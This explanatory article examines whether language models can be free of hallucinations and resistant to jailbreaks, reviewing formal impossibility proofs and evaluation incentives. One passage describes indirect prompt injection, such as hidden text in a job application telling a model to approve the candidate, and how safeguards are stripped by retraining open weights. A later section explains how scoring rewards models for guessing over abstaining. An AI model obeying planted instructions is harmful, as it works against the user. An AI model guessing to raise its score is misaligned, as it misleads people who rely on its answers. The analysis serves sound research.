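# Can language models be made free of hallucinations and resistant to jailbreaks?

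## What "hallucination-free" and "jailbreak-resistant" would mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Sometimes a model states a falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Sometimes a user can also word a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Developers have reduced both failures but eliminated neither. Whether anyone could eliminate them depends on how the models work and on what "eliminate" means.

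### From training text to answer

The model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, divides development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. During pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, learning to predict each next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

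Everything a base model can reproduce about the world is stored in its weights, which have limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (in effect, weights) and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a calculation that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. If 3.6 bits still holds at that size, which is far larger than any model Morris and colleagues trained, the weights could store about 1.9 trillion bits, or roughly a sixth of a bit per training token. That is too little to store the text word for word, so the model retains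 the regularities of the language and many particular facts, but loses others.

A base model also assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so each answer comes with an implied confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leaves base models close to calibrated in a narrower sense. They take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, and compare the total probability $\hat{p}(A)$ that the model assigns to $A$ with the probability $p(A)$ of $A$ in the training distribution. The gap $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$ should be small after pretraining. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over all possible texts would have $\delta =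 0$, though it would contain no information about the language. A calibrated model can still guess, for example by printing a date when it gives every date in the calendar a low probability.

Alignment tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. This stage uses far less data than pretraining and adjusts the same weights. It changes which replies the model tends to produce, but it can leave much of what the model learned in pretraining intact. NIST warns that attackers can later target this tuning to recover the capabilities it was supposed to curb.

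When someone uses an application built on a language model, the model receives their prompt together with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from whoever built the application. The software may also retrieve documents or records for that particular question, so the model can draw on text outside its weights. Safety classifiers may monitor the exchange. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs and block the model from responding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A promise about one may not hold for the other, because a system can block a reply that its model would have given.

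### Two kinds of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", which excludes errors such as garbled sentences that hardly anyone would believe.

The birthday is an error about the world. A statement can also contradict a document that the user supplied, whether or not the statement is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the FDA, the US drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the FDA approved it in 2019. Anyone with the article can catch that error. The paper also gives an example of a free-standing invention, a "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction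 in 1885, which the reader would have to check against zoological knowledge because there is no source document.

*Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review, calls the two standards factuality (agreement with real-world knowledge) and faithfulness (agreement with the supplied text). A summary can meet either standard without meeting the other. It is faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source, and adding a correct date missing from the source makes it unfaithful even if everything in it is true.

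The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" correspond only roughly to these. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, uses "intrinsic" for text that conflicts with the input and "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the training data. By that definition, an answer that matches the training data is not a hallucination even if the world has since changed and made it false, as when a user asks who holds an office today and gets the name of last year's holder.

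*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination directly shapes what a benchmark measures. It classes RAGTruth, a benchmark for systems that use retrieval, as a test of consistency with the input. A system could do very well on RAGTruth and still invent birthdays whenever it has no documents to draw on. A claim that a system is "hallucination-free" therefore needs to specify whether its output is free of conflict with the world, with the training data, or with the supplied text.

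### Jailbreaks, injected instructions and retraining

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and elicit outputs the system would normally refuse to give. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, which is probably the clearest way to distinguish jailbreaks from two things people confuse with them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and controls only the queries.

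In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. The user is often the victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them, so he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they were talking about jailbreaking.

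Retraining requires control of the weights. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and further training can then remove the refusals that alignment tuning added. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. Whoever runs a downloaded copy also decides whether to run a safety classifier with it. Jailbreak resistance is still useful in a model with public weights, but it only restrains people who don't change the weights.

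### Three strengths of claim

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a system can fail on an input once and not the next time. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a system fails on input $x$, where failing means hallucinating or, for jailbreak resistance, complying with a forbidden request.

An absolute claim is that $f(x) = 0$ for every possible $x$. For hallucination, this means that no question draws out a falsehood. For jailbreaks, it means that no wording works, which was the standard behind the 2026 demand that Claude Fable 5 have no jailbreaks. A single counterexample refutes an absolute claim, but testing can't establish one because there are too many possible inputs to try, so it requires a proof. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, though this is the judgement of a company with a product to sell, not a theorem. Impossibility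 proofs do exist for hallucination, but their assumptions need care.

A system can also satisfy an absolute claim by being useless. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". So an absolute claim is only interesting if it also says how useful the system remains. For hallucination, the natural measure is coverage, the share of questions the system answers. For jailbreaks, it is the share of harmless requests that still get a proper reply.

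A bounded-rate claim says that the average of $f(x)$ over a stated set of inputs $D$ stays below a stated number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

Such a claim might be that a model gives fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred on a given collection of medical questions, or fewer than one unsafe reply in a thousand on a given collection of known attacks. Tests can support claims like these, but they require more prompts as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A developer who sees no failure in 3,000 randomly drawn prompts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day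 in deployment. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs that $D$ leaves out.

A developer who calls a model jailbreak-resistant may mean that jailbreaks exist, but that finding one takes an attacker more money, skill or time than the result is worth. Makers of safes use a similar standard, rating their products by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with good tools. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5's classifiers is to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". How much a jailbreak is worth depends heavily on whether it is narrow, unblocking a single behaviour, or universal, unblocking a whole class of them. It also depends on whether the attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model or an ordinary tool.

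Hallucination mostly involves no attacker, so the corresponding claim is that the answers are worth more to users than the checking and damage that the remaining errors cause. This standard may be easy to meet for a first draft of a letter, but it may not be for a drug dose.

### Average case and worst case

A published hallucination rate is an average of $f(x)$ over questions that were not chosen to make the model fail. The average depends on the mix of questions, rising with more about obscure birthdays and falling with more about capital cities. Someone attempting a jailbreak looks for the input where $f(x)$ is largest, so a low average offers little protection if the maximum is high.

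Suppose a model fails on any given prompt with probability one in a million. A billion ordinary prompts then produce about 1,000 failures. For factual errors that would be a superb record. Now give the same odds to an adversary who can make independent attempts. The expected number of attempts before the first success is $1/p$, here a million, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

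$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which passes one half at about 693,000 attempts and 95% at about three million. At a cent per prompt, an even chance of success costs roughly $7,000.

Assuming that attempts are independent favors the defender, because an attacker can learn from a refusal. If each attempt raised the odds of the next by only 1%, the chance of success would pass one half after about 890 attempts, at a cost of about $9. The 1% is invented, but it shows how quickly an attacker who learns can overcome a small failure probability. Once somebody has published a universal jailbreak, other people's first attempt may work. The harms of hallucinations and jailbreaks also differ in kind. A thousand wrong answers scattered over a billion conversations are mostly separate mishaps, while a single failure can be catastrophic for the gravest misuse, as Jones and colleagues stress.

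The contrast is not perfect, because someone can set trap questions to make a model hallucinate, and a hospital has reason to care about the worst error as well as the average one. Many published figures for jailbreak resistance are also averages. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 prompts covering eleven kinds of hazard, then repeated the test with the prompts reworked by eleven known attack techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, which shows that good behaviour on plain requests and resistance under attack are separate properties. But 18.65% is an average over techniques the testers chose, and an attacker with the same list would use only the one that works.

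Jones and colleagues forecast worst-case risk from small tests. They sample many replies to each query, record what fraction are harmful, and find that even queries the model nearly always refuses can have a small chance of success. The risk of the worst query grows along a predictable curve as the number of queries rises, so they fit that curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it. From 900 queries they forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This method extends a bounded-rate claim much further than counting alone would. But it assumes that the attacker's prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the attacker does not adapt. An attacker who rewrites each prompt based on the last refusal breaks both assumptions.

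## Proofs that language models must sometimes hallucinate

Proofs about hallucination fall into three families. The first is statistical and deals with facts that are rare in the training text. The second deals with what any program can compute. The third grew out of a game in which an opponent reveals true statements to a learner one at a time. Most disagreement is about the proofs' premises, several of which describe a base model fairly well but a finished assistant badly.

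### Facts that appear once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the term "factoids" for statements that can't be checked against the training text unless the text mentions them. Their made-up example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A statement like 572 < 120523 is different, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

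They ask how often a model must produce false factoids when it generates text without a prompt, under assumptions that favor the model. The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in them is true.

Even so, some of the source's true statements will be missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their total probability by dividing the number of items that appeared exactly once by the size of the sample. If a birdwatcher's 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in the source, so they will make up about that share of its output. The model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones,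 and nearly all of them are false, so it generates falsehoods at a rate close to the share of training statements that appeared exactly once.

The full inequality holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; r_1 - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated factoids that are false. The once-seen rate $r_1$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $\text{Mis}$ measures miscalibration by grouping factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities and averaging the true probabilities within each group. It is half the sum, over all factoids, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and the group average. $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the number of true factoids per false one. The last term allows for an unrepresentative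 sample and shrinks as $n$ grows.

Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about somebody's lunch appear only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it describes. Nobody could raise this lower bound much, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the fraction of facts that appear only once. That model usually repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random.

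The proof holds only if every unseen factoid is about equally likely to be true, and real facts often don't meet this condition. If Wilkins eats at Salumeria every Tuesday, a model can learn the habit and guess well. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less about people with predictable eating habits, and that documents containing several related facts, which their setting excludes, could also lower the hallucination rate.

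The bound doesn't explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most published articles appear several times in a large corpus, on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so their once-seen rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. For obscure facts, though, more data may not help much, because developers remove duplicates from their training text and because in many long-tailed collections a constant fraction of the items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

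The bound is too weak to use for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect dates, so at 99% confidence the third term is $3/(0.01 \times 364)$, or about 0.82. The inequality then guarantees nothing unless more than 82% of the training statements concern people whose birthday appears only once.

### Generating text and recognising valid text

In the paper that supplied the birthday example, Kalai and colleagues get a stronger result by comparing text generation with a yes-or-no task. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. In their test, half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are picked at random from $E$. A classifier has to label each item as valid or an error. Any base model can be used as this classifier by counting a text as valid when the model gives it a probability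 above $1/|E|$.

Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then the share of errors in the text that the model generates satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts per error. The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap from the previous section, with $1/|E|$ as the threshold.

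The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of texts above the threshold. The classifier fails on valid texts outside $A$ and on errors inside it, and each kind of item makes up half the test, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{outside } A) + \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

The model assigns each error in $A$ a probability above $1/|E|$, so the second term is at most the probability that the model generates an error in $A$. The first term is at most $\delta$ more than the probability that the model generates a text outside $A$. The model assigns each valid text outside $A$ a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that probability, and errors contribute the rest. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

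This argument covers more than arbitrary facts, because a classifier can also fail when a pattern exists but the model is too crude to capture it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the letters and correctly counted one. A better model can remove that kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned.

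The inequality gives a useful lower bound only when errors far outnumber valid replies. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the correction term $|V|/|E|$ cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. If there are $C$ choices and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest classification error achievable by any model of the given type, then $\text{err} \ge 2(1-1/C)\,\text{opt}$. They apply it to trigram models, which predict each word from only the two words before it. Their example uses the prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same prompt beginning with "He". The pronoun is too far back to affect a trigram model's prediction, so across the two prompts the model chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

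The main objection concerns $\delta$, which Kalai and colleagues argue pretraining should make small. They take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. At $s=1$, the magnitude of the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ equals $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some small adjustment would lower the loss, so further training could easily improve the model. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is plausible for a large network.

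The argument no longer applies after alignment tuning, which optimizes for other objectives. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to any wider claim is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never errs, but its $\delta$ is large.

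### The example of 10,000 birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the reduction back into a once-seen bound. With $N$ training statements, and with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; r_1 - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, so the loss of 0.82 has gone. The bound now includes prompts and treats "I don't know" as a valid reply.

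Suppose a training corpus gives the birthdays of 10,000 people, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear once. Then $r_1$ is at most about 11%, not 20%, because it divides by the number of statements rather than the number of people. The other 8,000 birthdays each appear at least twice, so the corpus contains at least 18,000 statements. If they appear five times each, there are 42,000 statements and $r_1$ is 4.8%. For $r_1$ to be 20%, the corpus could contain only 10,000 statements in total. Kalai and colleagues give an illustration in which 20% of "birthday facts" appear once and a base model errs on at least 20% of them, which holds only if a fact is counted each time it appears.

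With 42,000 statements, 4.8% is a sensible estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee even that much. The sampling term is about 0.48 when $N$ is 42,000, which makes the lower bound negative. If the numbers of people and statements both grow ten-thousandfold, to 100 million and 420 million, the sampling term falls below 0.01 and the lower bound is about 3.5%, minus $\delta$.

The number of people seen once in the corpus indicates how many others it probably missed. The model may still get the once-seen people right, since it may have memorised their birthdays. The error rate assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Questions about Einstein lower the rate, and an assistant whose users mostly ask about their neighbours would have a much higher one.

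### A test with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the increase expected from the once-seen rate alone, but it is consistent with the inequality because miscalibration also rose.

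They then kept the once-seen rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving some training examples extra weight. In the bigram models, extra weight on 312 records, about 6% of the set, halved the hallucination rate in some runs. For a more realistic test, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. In one of these, T5-Small, with a once-seen rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept slowly improving in a model trained normally.

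But the same late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition early in training reduced hallucination in these models, but only by 8–10%, and combining early and late repetition helped none of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way may become more likely to produce the repeated facts, so some of the improvement could come from less varied output.

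The experiment supports the predicted direction of both effects in small models with synthetic facts, but it doesn't show how large the effects are in a frontier model. It also isn't a fully independent check on the theory. The published paper thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches their initials and affiliations.

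### The diagonal argument

The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) does not use calibration or probability. In the paper's formal world, a function $t$ gives the one correct output $t(s)$ for every input $s$. A language model is any program that always finishes and gives an output. It can be trained on any number of correct examples, for any finite time. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some input $s$ on which its output differs from $t(s)$.

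The construction adapts the method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models in some collection, at every stage of their training, as one sequence $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ The collection can be all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, which Xu and colleagues say covers every existing language model.
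2. List all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$
3. Draw up an infinite table of what each model outputs for each input.
4. Go down the diagonal and make the truth disagree with each entry, so that $t(s_0)$ differs from $h_0(s_0)$, $t(s_1)$ differs from $h_1(s_1)$, and so on.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input. To make each model wrong about infinitely many inputs, we can choose $t(s_i)$ to differ from the outputs of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, not just the output of $h_i$. The table below shows the start of both constructions, with invented outputs.

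| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $h_0$ | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Output of $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Output of $h_2$ | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Truth, one error each (diagonal entry plus 1) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Truth, endless errors (largest output from $h_0$ to $h_i$, plus 1) | 5 | 8 | 10 |

With the last row as the truth, $h_0$ is wrong from $s_0$ onward, $h_1$ from $s_1$ onward and $h_2$ from $s_2$ onward.

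The diagonal proof defines the truth as whatever the models don't output, and nothing in the proof connects this truth to birthdays, medicine or law. Xu and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they claim that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that there is a function the models get wrong, not that anyone will ever ask about it.

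Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples. Listing every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet takes at least $2^n$ steps, so a model with a polynomial time limit must fail once $n$ is large enough. Some logic problems have no general solution. But running out of time on a long list is a different fault from inventing a court case. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power, and most everyday factual questions are of that kind.

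Much of the argument also depends on Xu and colleagues' definition, which counts any output other than $t(s)$ as a hallucination. Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the truth constructed by diagonalization is a particular answer. This is why Kalai and colleagues can describe a program that never hallucinates without refuting the theorem. Xu and colleagues concede that the theorem no longer applies once a model receives outside knowledge, for example through retrieval.

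Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. If a model gave wrong answers for only finitely many programs, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by looking up those programs in a table of correct answers and using the model for the rest. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

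The correct answers in this proof aren't constructed to make the model fail, and programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate. But the proof assumes that the model must answer yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a model that can also say it can't determine the answer.

Mohsin and colleagues also use a counting argument. A program that takes $c$ bits to describe can't reproduce every possible function, because there are far more functions than programs of that length. This fits the fact that a model's weights can store only a finite amount of information. The argument shows that a model must lack some facts, but not that it must invent replacements for them. Their printed proof of infinitely many errors also contains a mistake. At step $k$, the proof contradicts the model numbered $k$ modulo $k+1$, which always equals $k$, so it contradicts each model only once. The version of this proof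 by Xu and colleagues works.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth that every possible language model sometimes gets wrong. (No program could compute that truth, because such a program would itself be a model that never errs.) They deny that this matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. If question number $i$ comes up with probability $2^{-i}$, the infinitely many questions from number 21 onward together come up about once in a million times. The diagonal construction guarantees errors by $h_k$ only from $s_k$ onward, and people may never type inputs that far down the list.

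They support this with a theorem that covers any truth, computable or not, and any fixed distribution of questions. Given enough correct training examples from that distribution, there is a training method that, with high confidence, brings the probability of hallucination below any chosen level.

The proof uses a very simple method that memorises every question and answer it receives and returns an empty string for any new question. An empty string counts as an error unless it is an acceptable answer, but the method succeeds because, with enough data, hardly any question is new.

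The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the questions, because the method may have to see nearly every string up to some length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth if it has to work for every truth and every distribution. They don't think practical models need that much data, because real language has regularities to exploit, but they make no assumption about what those regularities are.

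The theorem shows that the diagonal argument can't explain why a chatbot gets a birthday wrong, and Suzuki and colleagues are right to look for the cause in the data and the algorithm. But the theorem doesn't show that any practical amount of training would bring the error rate close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues also concede that whether rare errors are acceptable depends on the application.

They misread the once-seen bound when they set it aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala draw training data and future statements from the same source, and errors arise in their setting because a finite sample leaves facts out. The two results are still compatible. With a fixed source, fewer statements remain unseen as the sample grows, so the once-seen rate and the floor it sets both fall towards zero. In practice, they may fall very slowly for long-tailed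 facts.

### Valid output without full breadth

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game between a learner and an opponent. Both know the same list of sets, and the opponent picks one to represent all the valid statements. The opponent then reveals members of that set one at a time, so that every member eventually appears, but never gives examples of invalid statements. In Gold's version, the learner must settle on the set the opponent picked. For many lists, even simple ones, no learner can do this reliably.

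In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) gave the learner an easier task. It only has to reach a point after which everything it generates is a new member of the set, and it may make any finite number of mistakes first. They proved that a learner can always do this if the sets are infinite and the list of them is countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a hallucination is an output outside the set, the learner can in principle stop hallucinating eventually, even when it can never identify the true set.

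An example with integers shows why this is possible and what the learner gives up. Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each $k$, the set of integers from $-k$ upward. The opponent has so far revealed 5, −3 and 12. A learner that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen will never be wrong, whichever set is the true one.

A learner that must cover every valid output can't tell whether to include −4. If it outputs −4 and the true set stops at −3, it has hallucinated. If it waits for the opponent to reveal each negative number, it avoids hallucinating, but it will always be missing infinitely many valid outputs if the true set is all the integers. The opponent can keep the learner in this position forever by revealing another negative number each time the learner settles on where the set stops.

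Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied this conflict between validity and breadth in a setting with no opponent, where the learner receives random samples from the true set. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Miao and Kearns's experiment may show a mild version of this trade-off, since their models became more accurate in free generation by favouring facts that were repeated in training.

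This may not constrain a real assistant much. The game has no time limit, so the positive result could require more examples than exist. Full breadth is also an odd requirement for a product, because users need correct answers to their questions, not every true sentence in the language. But some breadth is still necessary, because a chatbot that only ever discusses the weather is valid but unhelpful, like a learner that only ever names larger numbers.

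The most important premise is probably the absence of false examples. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could learn to judge if a model's outputs stay within the true set. They proved that if the detector sees only true statements, its task is as hard as Gold's original game, and so impossible for most lists. On the number line, a detector that has seen nothing below −3 can't determine whether a model that outputs −4 has hallucinated. If experts also supply false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible in the limit for every countable list.

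Pretraining supplies mostly text to imitate, with few reliable labels of what is false. Developers can add such labels afterwards by having people or programs check a model's answers. The theorem gives them a reason to do so, but it doesn't establish how many labels a detector would need, and "in the limit" could again mean more than anyone can collect.

### What each proof assumes

| Result | Main assumptions | Real systems that satisfy them |
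|---|---|---|
| Once-seen bound (Kalai and Vempala) | A calibrated model; arbitrary facts; true and independent training statements; far more false statements than true ones | Base models, approximately, for obscure facts. Alignment tuning can break calibration. |
| Reduction to classification (Kalai and colleagues) | A small calibration gap $\delta$; true training text; many more errors than valid replies | Base models, approximately. Real training text contains errors, which should make matters worse. |
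| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | A truth built to contradict the listed models; one required answer to every input; no outside knowledge | Every model used alone is a program of the right kind, but no everyday subject is known to have such a truth. |
| Halting-problem argument (Mohsin and colleagues) | A yes-or-no verdict on every possible program | Any system that has to give such verdicts and may not decline |
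| Negligible errors (Suzuki and colleagues) | Correct training examples from the same distribution as the questions, possibly in exponential numbers | Narrow systems with a small, stable set of questions. No general assistant comes close. |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Only true examples; every valid statement must eventually be covered | Base models resemble this learner, though nobody requires them to cover everything. |
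| Limits of detection (Karbasi and colleagues) | A detector that learns only from true statements | Detectors trained without labelled falsehoods. Developers can supply the labels. |

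## Declining to answer as a way to avoid errors

Several of these proofs no longer apply if a system may reply "I don't know" without the reply counting as an error. A developer can then lower the error rate as far as they like by making the system abstain more often. Whether this is a good remedy depends on how many correct answers the system loses for each error it avoids.

### A program that never errs

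Kalai and colleagues argue that only base models must hallucinate. Their argument rests on a program that answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the database entries are correct, this program satisfies even the absolute claim that $f(x) = 0$ for every input $x$.

The argument is valid. It shows that neither statistics nor the limits of computation force every question-answering system to make things up.

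But the program avoids errors only because people checked every entry beforehand, and they have to update the entries when the world changes. Users' questions also have to match the stored ones. A user who asks for "gold's symbol" may want the chemical symbol Au or the currency code XAU. If the program guesses which one they mean, it will sometimes be wrong, but if it requires exact wording, it will decline most users' questions. Neither version can summarize a contract or plan a trip. *Introducing the First Hallucination-Free LLM* (Liberty, 2024), an April Fools' joke from the database company Pinecone, announced a model with 0% usefulness that never hallucinates because it answers nearly everything with "I don't know".

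A general assistant also can't check whether it has an answer the way the database program can check for an entry. A language model's weights contain no index of the facts they store, so the model needs some estimate of its chance of being right. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations aren't inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Abstaining would be enough to avoid hallucinations if models' estimates of their own uncertainty were reliable, but the database example doesn't show that they are.

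### Why common tests reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date, and no chance if it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that abstaining never gives the highest expected score on such a test, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right.

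"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, where a faulty repair scores the same as admitting that the model couldn't find one. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an abstention. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score when the search finds nothing.

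Developers often use the same scoring in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual reward in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never lowers a model's reward. A developer who reduces guessing will therefore usually see the model's headline scores fall, though none of this measures how much of today's hallucination comes from the incentive to guess.

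### A score with a confidence threshold

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this with a stated confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

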